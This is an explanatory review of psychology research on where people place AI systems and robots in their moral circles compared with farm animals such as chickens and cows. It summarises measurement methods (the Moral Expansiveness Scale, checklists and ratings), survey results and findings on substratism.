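# Where People Place AI and Robots Relative to Farm Animals in Moral Circle Studies

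## What is a moral circle, and where do farm animals stand in it?

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person thinks matter morally. Nearly everyone includes close family, but people disagree about strangers, criminals, animals, plants and landscapes. Psychologists have recently begun to ask about robots and artificial intelligence (AI) too. The circle is usually pictured as a set of rings, with the beings that matter most at the centre and those that matter least at the edge or beyond it. People tend to place AI far from the centre, but it is hard to judge how far without a reference point. Farm animals, or livestock (animals that people raise for food or other products, such as chickens, pigs and cows), are a good one because they are alive and familiar, and most people eat them.

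The best-known version of the idea comes from the philosopher Peter Singer's 1981 book *The Expanding Circle*. *A bolder One Health* describes his view as being that moral understanding advances when concern extends beyond family and clan to people and groups whose wellbeing does not directly affect us. Singer was writing about ethics and history, but psychologists have used his idea more narrowly, to find out who and what a particular person includes in the circle now.

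In this research, as in philosophy, a moral patient is a being that can be wronged, and a moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong and be held responsible for it. A healthy adult is both, while a newborn baby is only a patient. Most philosophers treat animals as patients only. *Animal Morality* recounts the philosopher Mark Rowlands's argument that some animals may act out of sympathy or spite, yet probably lack the concepts and self-reflection that responsibility requires. So a chicken's place in someone's moral circle depends on its patiency, meaning whether and how much it can be wronged.

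Whether people see a being as a moral patient depends partly on mind perception, the mental capacities they believe it has, whether or not it has them. In a 2007 survey, the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people sort minds along two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency covers self-control, judgment, communication, thought and memory, while experience covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness. People hold a being responsible to the extent that they credit it with agency, and grant it moral rights to the extent that they credit it with experience. ("Agency" here means a mental capacity, which is different from being a moral agent, though the two often go together.) Sentience, the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, belongs to the experience dimension.

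### How researchers measure the circle

The simplest way to measure a moral circle is a checklist. Participants tick the beings they feel morally obliged to show concern for, and the researcher counts the ticks. The method goes back to Laham (2009). *Expanding the moral circle* reports three studies in which people who decided which entities to exclude ended up with larger circles than people who decided which to include. The percentage of people who "include" a pig therefore depends partly on which of these decisions they were asked to make. Most later checklists ask people to tick the beings they would include, which gives the smaller circle. Comparing two animals on the same list is safer than relying on either percentage alone.

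A checklist also treats concern as all or nothing. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, objected that real concern comes in degrees, and built the Moral Expansiveness Scale (MES) to capture them. Participants first read an explanation of moral circles. They then sort 30 entities, three from each of ten categories, into four zones:

- The inner circle, worth 3 points, is for entities that deserve the highest concern. The participant feels an obligation to ensure their welfare and a personal responsibility for how they are treated.
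- The outer circle, worth 2 points, is for moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of obligation.
- The fringes, worth 1 point, are for minimal concern, with no obligation or responsibility.
- Outside the boundary, worth 0, are entities for which concern would be "extreme or nonsensical".

The points add up to a total between 0 and 90. In the first study, 117 US adults recruited online averaged 44.2, with a standard deviation of 12.3. This average is about one and a half points per entity, halfway between the fringes and the outer circle.

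Crimston and colleagues originally included a category of objects, such as rocks. They dropped it because most participants struggled to think about the moral standing of an object and because the answers were inconsistent with one another. The standard scale therefore includes no manufactured things, and researchers who want to place a robot on it must add one.

The ring definitions also combine concern for a being with responsibility for it. Someone might think it terrible to torture a chicken but feel no personal responsibility for chickens, and no ring clearly fits that view. In one experiment in *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self*, Song, Klebl and Bastian (2023) avoided this problem by keeping the 30 entities and asking participants how much moral concern they felt for each, from 1 to 7.

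Thirty judgments take time, so Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018) cut the list to ten in *Moral expansiveness short form*. They gave the full scale to 143 US adults and kept the one entity from each category whose ratings best tracked the rest of that category. Among "high-sentience" animals they kept the dolphin, ahead of the chimpanzee and the cow. Among "low-sentience" animals they kept the fish, which did slightly better than the chicken and much better than the bee. This method suited the aim of measuring how expansive a person is, but the short form is less useful for studying livestock because it contains neither a cow nor a chicken. Researchers often report the score as an average from 0 to 3 instead of a total. Song and colleagues, for instance, found averages of 1.66 among US adults and 1.76 among Australian students.

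A third group of methods uses ratings instead of rings. Participants may rate how much concern they feel for each being on a scale from 1 to 7, or how wrong it would be to harm it on a scale from 0 to 100. Harm ratings are practical for unusual cases such as robots, because participants can answer without a theory of moral circles. However, they measure something different from concern, since a person who thinks it very wrong to kick a cow may feel no duty to help one.

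All these tools yield both a score for the person, such as the MES total, and a score for the entity, such as the average ring in which people put a cow. Confusing the two is misleading, because people with the same total can place entities differently. In an invented example, a researcher replaces the rose bush on the MES with a robot, so the total still runs from 0 to 90. Maria and Tom agree about the other 28 entities, which earn 42 points from each of them. Maria places the chicken in the outer circle (2 points) and leaves the robot outside (0), while Tom does the reverse. Both total 44, almost exactly the US average, so they are equally expansive by that measure, even though Maria ranks the chicken two rings above the robot and Tom ranks it two rings below.

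Averaging by entity helps, but it can also mislead. The chicken and the robot each average 1 across Maria and Tom, although neither of them ranks the two equally. The most informative result for comparing AI with livestock would be a count of how many people put one above the other. Published studies seldom report this, so averages for each entity are usually the best data available.

### What a low place can mean

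A low score can mean several things. The harshest is exclusion, where the person thinks the being has no moral claim at all. On the MES, this is a 0. On a checklist, an empty box can mean either exclusion or mild concern without a felt obligation, and the data can't distinguish the two.

A being can also be inside the circle but rank lower than others. Someone who puts dogs in the inner circle and pigs on the fringes still includes pigs. Group averages obscure the difference between low rank and exclusion. An average of 1 may mean that everybody chose the fringes, or that a third of people chose the inner circle and the rest chose "outside". In the 2016 data, the group made up of chicken, fish and bee scored 2.64 out of a possible 9, with a standard deviation of 2.30. A spread nearly as large as the average suggests real disagreement between people rather than a shared view that such animals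 matter a little. The distinction between exclusion and low rank may take years to learn. *The developmental origins of moral concern* reports that older children exclude fewer entities entirely and make finer gradations instead.

Finally, people may care a good deal about a being and still put something else ahead of its interests. Crimston and colleagues asked people to weigh the habitats of chimpanzees and other great apes against a stable cost of living in America, and a person could care about apes and still choose the cost of living. According to *Humans first* (Caviola, 2022), the vast majority of people side with humans when human and animal interests conflict.

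*Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports an experiment in which 603 Americans judged whether it would be permissible to kill or destroy 10 entities to save 100 of the same type. Some participants judged cases about human adults and children, others cases about dogs and pigs, and a third group cases about paintings and chairs. Higher numbers meant more permissible, and the averages were 3.28 for humans, 4.70 for animals and 5.83 for objects. Participants thus found killing animals to save more of them easier to justify than doing the same with humans, but harder to justify than destroying objects. They never had to weigh one type against another, so the result does not depend on anyone valuing a human life above a pig's. The animal average does combine pigs with dogs, which matters, as the next figures show.

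### Farm animals beside people, pets and trees

The MES is the main source that puts people, animals and plants on one list. The table gives the average ring for each group in two US samples, from 0 (outside) to 3 (inner circle). The 2016 figures are the published group totals divided by three. The 2018 figures come from the roughly half of 518 people whom Crimston and colleagues randomly assigned to the full scale.

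| Group | Entities in it (2016 list) | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | family member, close friend, partner | 2.97 | 2.90 |
| Ingroup | American citizen, neighbour, co-worker | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| Revered people | US president, soldier, charity worker | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| Stigmatized people | gay person, mentally disabled person, refugee | 1.78 | 1.79 |
| Outgroup | foreigner, political opponent, person of another religion | 1.51 | 1.54 |
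| High-sentience animals | chimpanzee, dolphin, **cow** | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| Environment | coral reef, old-growth forest, Grand Canyon | 1.18 | 1.36 |
| Low-sentience animals | **chicken**, fish, bee | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| Plants | redwood, apple tree, rose bush | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| Villains | murderer, terrorist, child molester | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The group that includes cows ranks about a quarter of a ring below human outgroups. The group that includes chickens ranks lower, close to trees and rose bushes, with a gap of 0.04 in 2016 and 0.11 in 2018. Both animal groups rank well above murderers and terrorists. Crimston and colleagues excluded participants who ranked villains above family or ingroup members, judging that they were not taking the task seriously. But they excluded only nine people for any reason from the 2016 sample, too few to change the villains' position much.

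These are group averages, however, and neither study published a figure for the cow or the chicken alone. The cow is grouped with two widely admired wild animals, and the chicken with an insect, the bee. The bee may be lowering its group's average, so the results don't show that Americans put chickens level with rose bushes. The short form gives some evidence about single entities. On it, the fish averaged 1.28, above the apple tree (1.08) but below the old-growth forest (1.41) and the dolphin (1.48).

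People who care about some animals also tend to care about others. In the 2016 sample, people who gave high scores to chickens, fish and bees strongly tended to give high scores to cows, chimpanzees and dolphins (a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match). Scores for chickens, fish and bees were less closely correlated with scores for plants (0.66), and only weakly correlated with scores for human outgroups, such as foreigners (0.26).

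The best evidence for how people rank animals comes from Leite, Dhont and Hodson (2019), in *Longitudinal Effects of Human Supremacy Beliefs and Vegetarianism Threat on Moral Exclusion*. They gave Laham's checklist, with 20 animals on it, to 219 US adults, about three quarters of whom ate meat without restriction, and reported the share who ticked each animal.

| Category | Share of people who felt obliged to show concern |
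|---|---|
| Companion animals | dog 90%, cat 81%, horse 77% |
| Appealing wild animals | dolphin 79%, chimpanzee 76%, bear 62%, kangaroo 60% |
| Farm animals | cow 58%, duck 55%, sheep 55%, goat 53%, pig 51%, chicken 49%, turkey 46% |
| Unappealing wild animals | frog 39%, starfish 38%, bat 38%, crocodile 36%, snake 31%, snail 29% |

Averaged over the animals in each row, the shares are roughly 83%, 69%, 52% and 35%. Leite and colleagues found that the difference between each category and the next was statistically reliable, both at the start and when the same people answered again 16 months later. Farm animals rank far below pets and clearly above snakes and snails.

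If cows fall some 20 points behind dolphins and chimpanzees when people judge each animal separately, as in the checklist, then the MES average for "high-sentience animals" probably overstates the moral standing people give cows. We can only guess by how much, because the two methods use different questions.

Among familiar mammals, the gap is widest between dogs (90%) and pigs (51%). *The Moral Divide Between High- and Low-Status Animals* (Krings, Dhont and Salmen, 2021) cites dogs and pigs as animals that people value differently despite their comparable mental and emotional abilities. Psychologists class such differences as speciesism, which means giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species. *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* (Pauketat, 2021) points out that speciesism includes preferring some animals over others, though the word usually brings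 to mind placing humans above animals.

Krings and colleagues used the same categories in Britain but replaced the tick boxes with ratings of concern from 1 to 7. Among 196 adults, companion animals averaged 5.49, appealing wild animals 5.38 and food animals 4.47. In a second sample of 254, the averages were 6.06 for companion animals, 5.60 for appealing wild animals, 5.02 for food animals and 4.00 for unappealing wild animals. The order matched the American results, but food animals scored above the midpoint of the scale in both samples, so the typical British participant professed a fair amount of concern for them. In contrast, barely half of people ticked them on the American checklist, and the chicken's group was rated near the fringes on the MES. Nationality may explain some of the difference, but the format surely explains much of it, because a rating lets people express moderate concern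 and a checklist doesn't. A claim that some being stands "low" is therefore only as good as its comparison with other beings on the same scale in the same study.

The gap between companion animals and food animals was also larger among participants in Krings and colleagues' samples who believed more strongly that humans are superior to animals. Companion animals outscored food animals by about 0.7 points in each sample among people one standard deviation below the average on that belief, and by about 1.35 points among people one standard deviation above it.

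In *Animal Images Database*, Possidónio, Graça and colleagues (2019) asked 509 people in Portugal to each rate 12 photographs from a set of 120 animal photographs. Mammals drew the strongest feelings of care and protection. Spiders and their relatives, worms, and shellfish such as mussels and clams drew the weakest. Cats and dolphins scored high, mosquitoes and flies scored low, and turkeys, like frogs, scored near the midpoint.

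The same participants also rated how acceptable it is to kill each animal for human consumption, which produced a different order. Amphibians were the least acceptable class to kill, ahead of mammals. Shellfish, fish, octopuses and squid, snails, and crabs and their relatives were the most acceptable. Care ratings correlated mostly with how cute people found the animals, and killing ratings mostly with how edible they found them. These correlations don't show whether eating an animal lowers its standing. A frog and a turkey can get the same care rating but different killing ratings, so a ranking of beings by how wrong it is to harm them may not match a ranking by concern for them.

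Most studies leave fish out of the "food animal" category or treat them as wildlife, even though people eat them in large numbers. Ioannidou notes in *Minding some animals but not others* that research has concentrated on farmed land animals and paid little attention to fish and other aquatic animals that people eat. Insects are nearly as scarce in these studies. The MES includes a bee and the Portuguese set includes several insect species, but the American and British lists of Leite, Krings and their colleagues include no insects.

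### Which farm animal?

"Livestock" is therefore not one rank, and studies differ in which animals stand for it.

| Study | Country | Farm animals included | Separate figure for each? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimston and colleagues, full MES | US | cow, chicken | No, each averaged with two other animals |
| Crimston and colleagues, short form | US | none (a fish is the nearest) | Yes, for the fish |
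| Leite and colleagues | US | cow, duck, sheep, goat, pig, chicken, turkey | Yes |
| Krings and colleagues | Britain | cow, duck, sheep, pig, chicken, turkey | No, one average for all six |
| *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* | US | pig | No, combined with the dog |
| Possidónio and colleagues | Portugal | cow, pig, turkey and goose, among others | Published analysis by biological class |

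Only Leite and colleagues' article allows a direct comparison of chickens with other livestock. Chickens came 9 percentage points below cows and 2 below pigs, and turkeys came 3 points below chickens. Leite and colleagues tested differences between categories, not between individual animals, so the gap between cows and chickens deserves some trust and the gap between pigs and chickens very little. The 12-point range within livestock is much smaller than the 41-point gap between chickens and dogs, but it is large enough that cows were closer to kangaroos and bears than to turkeys. A study that used cows as its only farm animal would place livestock about 11 points below the average for appealing wild animals, while all seven farm animals together fall about 17 points below it.

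In the British data, participants who gave one of the six food animals a high rating tended to rate the others highly too. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a person's answers to a set of items move together, was 0.98 in one sample and 0.96 in the other, close to the maximum of 1. This doesn't show that the differences between animals are trivial, because alpha doesn't measure whether some animals are rated higher than others on average. If every participant had rated chickens exactly one point below cows, alpha would have been just as high.

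All these samples came from online panels, social networks or university mailing lists in Western countries, and none was nationally representative. Leite and colleagues expected the same general pattern elsewhere, but with different animals in the categories. For example, the kangaroo might count as food or as an unappealing animal in Australia.

The choice of animal matters most in studies that include AI, because the farm animal in them is usually the chicken, which ranks near the bottom of livestock. If people rank a robot below a chicken, they very probably rank it below a cow too, but a robot ranked slightly above a chicken may still rank below pigs, sheep and cows.

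## Where do people put "AI" and "robots" in a moral circle?

The MES includes no machines. Two years after publishing it, lead author Charlie Crimston asked on the science news site Medical Xpress (2018) whether robots should also have a place in the moral circle. Crimston suggested the answer could depend on whether people think robots feel pain, pleasure or fear, and on whether people are looking for reasons to include or exclude them.

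Two studies are the main sources on where people place machines. *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) added "robot" and "AI" to a shortened MES. *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers* (Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos, 2021) asked about a supercomputer, an intelligent robot and a self-driving car. Both teams collected their data before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their results are a baseline from before conversation with a machine became common.

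### Robots and AI on a twelve-entity scale

Pauketat and Anthis belong to the Sentience Institute, a research organisation. Pauketat wrote in 2021 that the institute regards expanding the moral circle as a key strategy for reducing the risk of suffering on an enormous scale. They surveyed 300 Americans through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research, and dropped 17 who failed an attention check. The remaining 283 were young (34 on average), mostly female, mostly White and liberal-leaning, so they don't represent Americans as a whole. About 39% said they owned a robot or AI device.

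Participants first read a definition of "robots/AI" as intelligent entities that humans build, such as robots, virtual copies of human brains or problem-solving computer programs, with or without a body, now or in the future. This definition is so broad that one participant could have been picturing a robot vacuum cleaner and another a simulated person.

Later in the survey, participants placed 12 entities in the four MES zones, scored from 3 points for the inner circle to 0 for outside. Six were people: a family member, a neighbour, a person of a different religion, a charity worker, a refugee and a murderer. The others were a chimpanzee, a chicken (the only farm animal), an apple tree, a coral reef, a robot and AI. The average total was 17.29 out of 36, or 1.44 points per entity, almost the same as the per-entity average on the original 30-entity scale.

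The article reports this total rather than an average for each entity. The order comes from a later paper that Anthis co-wrote, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025). According to its summary of the 2022 results, people placed AI and robots at the fringes of the circle, further out than apple trees and murderers.

AI and robots ranked below murderers, but it is hard to turn that into a score. In Crimston and colleagues' two samples, murderers, terrorists and child molesters as a group scored 0.37 and 0.46. If murderers alone scored that low, AI and robots averaged less than half a point, closer to "outside" than to the fringes, which have a value of 1. But murderers alone may well score higher than a group that includes child molesters. If AI scored close to 1, murderers must have scored above 1, more than double the group's score in either sample. The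 true figure for AI could lie anywhere in between.

Ladak and colleagues don't mention the chicken in their summary. AI could have outranked it only if participants had placed chickens below apple trees. In the earlier US samples, chickens, fish and bees as a group ranked slightly above plants. So AI very probably ranked below the chicken in 2021, though the evidence is indirect.

### A supercomputer, an intelligent robot and a self-driving car

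Rottman and colleagues focused on the trade-offs that a person's total score hides. Across three studies with 985 participants, they compared "tree-huggers", who give more moral worth to animals and nature than to human outgroups, with "human-lovers", who do the reverse. More than a third of participants valued nature over outgroups. The two types gave out the same amount of moral worth overall, but tree-huggers were more inclined to attribute mental capacities to animals and less inclined to attribute them to outgroup members.

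The placement of machines is a side result of this work. Ladak and colleagues report that participants put the supercomputer, the intelligent robot and the self-driving car at the fringes of the moral circle. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the US public, cites the study when it summarizes earlier research as showing that robots and AI receive less moral consideration than almost all other entities, including animals and the environment. The two summaries support ranking machines below animals in general, but neither gives the distance between a machine and any particular animal, such as a cow or a chicken.

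Still, the choice of machines helps check whether "AI" scored low because the term is vague, which was a possibility with the two broad labels Pauketat and Anthis used. A self-driving car is specific and has little in common with a supercomputer except that both compute, yet people put them in the same zone. They also put the robot in the fringes, even though it was called "intelligent."

### Have the placements changed since ChatGPT?

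Papers from 2025 still rely on this older evidence. Ladak and colleagues cite both studies on where people place AI in the moral circle, and *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* cites Rottman and colleagues. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) also says that people routinely exclude AI, but notes that they express some concern for AI welfare and rights.

The tree-hugger research has since expanded well beyond its original American samples, but it has added no newer evidence on how people rank robots or AI. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (2025) reanalysed surveys of 7,443 students and about 640,000 people in nationally representative samples. At least 25% valued nature over humans, and about 35% valued humans over nature.

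The Sentience Institute has turned its attention to other measures. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) lists ratings of named AI systems, studies of prejudice against AI, and another wave of the AIMS survey, the institute's repeated, nationally representative US survey on AI, morality and sentience, but no new MES placements. AI's place may have shifted, because the summary also reports that moral concern for AI welfare in the AIMS survey rose significantly between 2021 and 2023. But AI could have moved up within the fringes and still rank below a chicken, and only a new study that puts both on one scale would show whether it does.

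### Concern for AI is largely separate from concern for chickens

Pauketat and Anthis looked for patterns in people's answers, such as whether those who care more than average about chickens also care more than average about AI. They used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together across participants. They included the 12 placements and 26 other questions about AI, covering its mental capacities, the worth of its feelings, fairness towards it, and support for AI rights.

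The method gives each question a "loading" on each group. A loading near 0 means the question is barely related to the group, and one near 1 means it is closely related. Pauketat and Anthis used 0.35 as the cut-off. They found six groups, and the placements fell mostly into two, "comfortable expansion" and "novel expansion". A third group, "practical consideration", consisted mainly of questions about fairness and rights for AI.

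| Entity placed | Comfortable expansion | Novel expansion | Practical consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person of a different religion | **0.78** | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Neighbour | **0.70** | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Charity worker | **0.70** | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Refugee | **0.68** | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Chimpanzee | **0.57** | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Chicken | **0.49** | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Murderer | **0.43** | −0.03 | 0.01 |
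| Apple tree | 0.28 | **0.46** | −0.06 |
| Coral reef | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| AI | 0.16 | **0.37** | **0.39** |
| Robot | 0.13 | **0.35** | **0.37** |
| Family member | 0.13 | −0.11 | 0.00 |

Concern for chickens was associated mainly with concern for people and chimpanzees. Concern for robots and AI was associated with concern for apple trees, and slightly more strongly with support for AI rights. The family member didn't fit into any group, probably because nearly everyone puts family in the inner circle, which leaves little variation to analyse.

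The groups show which placements tend to vary together across participants, not how highly people rank each entity. The murderer and the charity worker fall in the same group, even though people place them far apart, because participants who placed charity workers further in than other participants did also tended to place murderers further in. Likewise, the link between AI and apple trees doesn't mean that people value the two equally.

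That link is also weak. The robot's loading only just reached the cut-off, and the six-group model fitted the answers imperfectly. Its score on the Tucker-Lewis index, a common measure of fit, was 0.88, and researchers often want at least 0.90. The separation between machines and people is clearer, since the robot's loading on the group with neighbours and refugees was 0.13, compared with 0.49 for the chicken.

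Other results from the same survey are consistent with this. Pauketat and Anthis measured how far participants excluded AI from fairness, using statements such as "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too". The average exclusion score was 5.00 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the typical participant leaned towards excluding AI. People with wider moral circles excluded AI a little less, but the correlation was only −0.26, and part of it must come from the two machines included in the MES total. Meat-eaters and people who restricted animal products in their diet did not differ reliably in how far they excluded AI, which suggests that concern for AI is not simply an extension of concern for animals.

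### Today's AI and tomorrow's

The MES did not specify whether "robot" and "AI" meant current or future ones, and participants rated future AI as having more of a mind than current AI. They answered six questions about AI that existed in 2021 and the same six about AI that will exist in the future, on a scale from 0 to 100. Three questions were about cognitive capacities, such as thinking analytically, and three were about emotional capacities, such as having feelings. The average was 36.38 for current AI and 54.76 for future AI.

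Most of the difference was about emotion. Participants thought current and future AI had similar cognitive capacities, but they expected future AI to feel more. They also gave more weight to its feelings. When asked whether the AI's feelings are worth the same as human feelings, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("definitely"), they averaged 1.92 for current AI and 3.15 for future AI, both below the midpoint.

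A participant who pictured a 2021 voice assistant while filling in the MES may therefore have placed "AI" further out than one who pictured a future machine with feelings. The average ring mixes these two kinds of answer in unknown proportions. Pauketat and Anthis similarly urged researchers to specify whether they mean present or future AI. They did not ask participants to rate a chicken's mind on the same six questions, so the 36 and the 55 do not allow a direct comparison with livestock.

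### Who gives AI more consideration?

Pauketat and Anthis tested more than a dozen traits and attitudes as predictors. Four stood out across most of the outcomes:

- Substratism, which means giving a being less moral weight because it is made of non-biological material. Six statements measured it.
- Techno-animism, the belief that technological objects have something like a spirit or life force. One item describes the boundaries between humanity, nature and technology as vague.
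- Identification with science-fiction fans, measured with items such as "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan".
- Positive emotions towards AI, namely respect, admiration, compassion, awe and excitement.

The table shows how each was related to three outcomes. The figures are standardised coefficients, so 0.48 means that an increase of one standard deviation in the predictor is associated with an increase of 0.48 standard deviations in the outcome.

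| Predictor | Excluding AI from fairness | Mind of future AI | MES total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substratism | 0.48 | −0.30 | −0.18 (unreliable) |
| Techno-animism | −0.38 | 0.28 | 0.02 (unreliable) |
| Science-fiction fan identity | −0.36 | 0.30 | 0.07 (unreliable) |
| Positive emotions towards AI | −0.29 | 0.19 | 0.08 (unreliable) |
| Variance that the full model explained | 70% | 44% | 17% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Pauketat and Anthis added the predictors in stages, and each coefficient comes from the stage when they added that predictor. They added science-fiction identity early, so its coefficient is not adjusted for substratism or emotion, while the coefficient for positive emotions is adjusted for nearly all the other predictors.

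The science fiction result is still interesting because being glad to be a fan has no obvious moral content. Stories about sympathetic robots may make people more open to them, but it is just as possible that people already drawn to the idea of thinking machines seek out such stories. A survey at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some other factors predicted less than expected. A preference for social hierarchies, which goes along with speciesism, was not reliably related to excluding AI, and neither was the feeling that robots threaten jobs and safety. The general tendency to see human-like minds in nonhuman things predicted how much mind people saw in current AI and how much they valued its feelings, but none of the other outcomes.

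Younger participants were more open to AI on some questions. When asked whether future AI's feelings are worth the same as human feelings, Generation Z (18 to 25) averaged 3.61 and Millennials (26 to 41) averaged 3.31, compared with 2.54 for Generation X (42 to 57) and 1.84 for Boomers (58 to 76). The two younger groups also showed more support for AI rights. But they didn't have wider moral circles overall, since all four groups had similar MES totals, and the groups saw similar amounts of mind in current AI. Pauketat and Anthis had not planned this analysis in advance, and their sample contained only 22 Boomers, so the figure for the oldest group is rough. It's also impossible to tell from one survey whether people become less open to AI as they age or whether these generations will always differ.

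The researchers also tried to measure behaviour by giving each participant a $2 bonus and letting them donate some of it to one of five organisations. Two of these, Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund, work on behalf of animals and nature. The other three, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Reducing Suffering, focus on future suffering or risks from technology. Participants gave 29 cents on average, most often to the animal and nature organisations. The strongest predictor of giving was a diet that restricted animal products.

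This makes the donations a poor test of concern for AI. People who excluded AI less donated slightly more (the correlation between exclusion and donation size was −0.15), and Pauketat and Anthis suggested that moral consideration might spread from animals to AI or from AI to animals. But a generous person might donate more and also answer more kindly about robots, without either attitude influencing the other.

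### Does substratism explain AI's low place, or restate it?

Substratism was the strongest predictor of excluding AI from fairness, but the two measures overlap. One of the six substratism items reads "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans". Someone who agrees with it has already ranked AI below humans, so it is unsurprising if they also disagree that fairness applies to artificial beings. Participants also answered the substratism questions first, and some may have tried to keep their later answers consistent with them.

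Substratism also predicted how much mind people expected future AI to have, which is a fairer test because the question has no moral wording. Each extra point on the seven-point substratism scale went with about 5 points less expected mind on the 100-point scale, so the substratism scale captures more than the same moral judgment stated twice. But this result also makes high scores harder to interpret. Someone might agree that AI counts for less than humans because they doubt it will ever feel anything, not because they care what it is made of. That person would score high on substratism without holding the prejudice the word describes.

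The MES total comes from placing entities in rings rather than agreeing with statements about AI, but it can't show whether substratism has a large effect on AI's place or none. Substratism had only a weak effect on the total, and the effect was no longer significant once Pauketat and Anthis corrected for the number of tests they had run. But ten of the 12 entities are not machines, so even a strong effect on the other two would look small in the total. Each extra point of substratism lowered the total by an estimated 0.60 points. If the whole drop came equally from the robot and AI, each would fall by 0.30 of a ring per point, and two people three points apart on substratism would place AI almost a full ring apart.

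Experiments can better test whether material matters by varying it while keeping other features the same. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reports six experiments on perfectly human-like robots. People denied these robots human-like attributes because they were not biological beings, and also to avoid discomfort about using them for unpleasant tasks. This is firmer evidence that material matters, although it concerns the attributes people grant to robots, not which ring of the moral circle they would place them in.

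*Substratism* (Ladak, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) introduced an eight-item scale and tested it in five preregistered studies with 2,129 participants. People who scored higher were more likely to favor humans and animals over AI in moral dilemmas and in decisions about charity. Scores also predicted whether participants chose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition. That choice is a better check on the scale than another opinion question because it doesn't repeat the scale's wording.

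The new studies also changed the understanding of substratism, which Pauketat had described in 2021 as a psychological process similar to speciesism. In the 2022 survey, substratism correlated only weakly (0.16) with the preference for social hierarchies that underpins speciesism. *Substratism* reports weak or no correlations with other prejudices and their underlying causes, so looking down on machines apparently isn't just part of a general tendency to look down on others.

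In *Substratism, Societal Collapse, & The Origin of Continents*, the physicist and science communicator Sabine Hossenfelder describes a new study in which participants imagined computer-run duplicates of people and pigs that matched the originals in every thought, memory and feeling, including pain. When they had to choose, participants favoured protecting one biological pig over 1,000 digital pigs, and one biological human over about 1,000 digital humans.

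A mild preference for the familiar is unlikely to explain such a large ratio. The ratio is also about the same for both species, as we would expect if people were discounting the material and not the kind of mind. However, round figures like these may partly reflect which numbers participants could choose from. People who read that a digital pig feels pain may also not believe it, in which case doubt about its mind is still part of the explanation. Because each choice was between an original and its own copies, the results don't show whether people would save a digital human or a living pig.

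## How do named systems such as ChatGPT compare with a chicken or an ant?

The studies of broad labels such as "AI" and "robot" predate ChatGPT, and readers can only infer from them how AI ranks relative to the chicken. For a direct comparison that includes recent systems, Ladak and colleagues' 2025 paper had Americans rate 14 real AI systems and 12 other entities, including a chicken and an ant, on the same scales in the same survey.

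They recruited 1,108 people through Prolific and kept the 975 who passed all four attention checks. The sample matched the US population on age, sex and ethnicity, though not necessarily on politics or education. Each participant rated 13 of the 26 entities, chosen at random, so roughly 490 people rated each one. The AI systems were:

- four text-based programs: ChatGPT, the companion chatbot Replika, the mental health chatbot Wysa, and AgentGPT, which breaks a goal into steps and carries them out
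- the voice assistants Alexa and Siri
- the image generator DALL-E
- two game-playing programs: AlphaZero (chess, Go and shogi) and Cicero (the negotiation game Diplomacy)
- four robots: the Roomba vacuum cleaner, the four-legged industrial robot Spot, the humanoid Sophia and the robot puppy Jennie
- a Tesla "Full Self-Driving" car

The other entities were an adult human, a toddler, a chimpanzee, a cat, a chicken, a crab, an ant, a corporation, a river, a hard drive, a rock and a plate. The chicken was the only farm animal.

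Participants saw a name, a photograph and a two-sentence description of each entity. The chicken's description covered egg-laying, social hierarchies and communication, but not meat, so some people may have pictured a backyard hen rather than a chicken raised for meat. The AI descriptions included the name of the company behind each system and what the system does for its users.

Participants then answered eight questions about the entity, two for each rating, on sliders from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal"):

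- Agency: how far it can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can exercise self-control.
- Experience: how far it can feel physical or emotional pain, and how far it can feel pleasure.
- Moral agency: how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome.
- Moral patiency: how wrong it would be for someone to harm the entity, and how far it deserves moral concern.

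The patiency rating therefore averages a harm question and a concern question. Answers to the two mostly moved together (Cronbach's alpha was 0.88).

### Every AI system ranked below the ant

The chicken and the ant both ranked above every AI system on moral patiency, although the ant ranked lowest of the five animals. The AI systems' averages ranged from 18.41 for Roomba to 35.92 for Jennie. The rock came last at 11.74, and the adult human averaged 95.39.

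ChatGPT fell in the middle of the AI group. It scored a little above Alexa, Siri, AlphaZero, Cicero and Roomba, about the same as Replika and Wysa, and a little below Jennie, Sophia, Spot and the Tesla.

Ladak and colleagues measured the gaps between entities in standard deviations, calling a gap large if it was at least 0.8 and medium if it was between 0.5 and 0.8. All 14 systems fell below the chicken by a large gap, and 12 of them also fell below the ant by a large gap. The other two, Jennie and Sophia, fell below the ant by a medium gap.

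If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, even a large gap of 0.8 means that a randomly chosen rating of an ant is higher than a randomly chosen rating of ChatGPT only about 71% of the time. A minority of participants could therefore have rated ChatGPT above the ant, even though the ant's average was higher. The survey data could show how large that minority was, because about a quarter of participants (some 230 people) must have rated any given pair, such as ChatGPT and the chicken. The article reports averages rather than these head-to-head counts, but Ladak and colleagues released the data, so other researchers could work them out.

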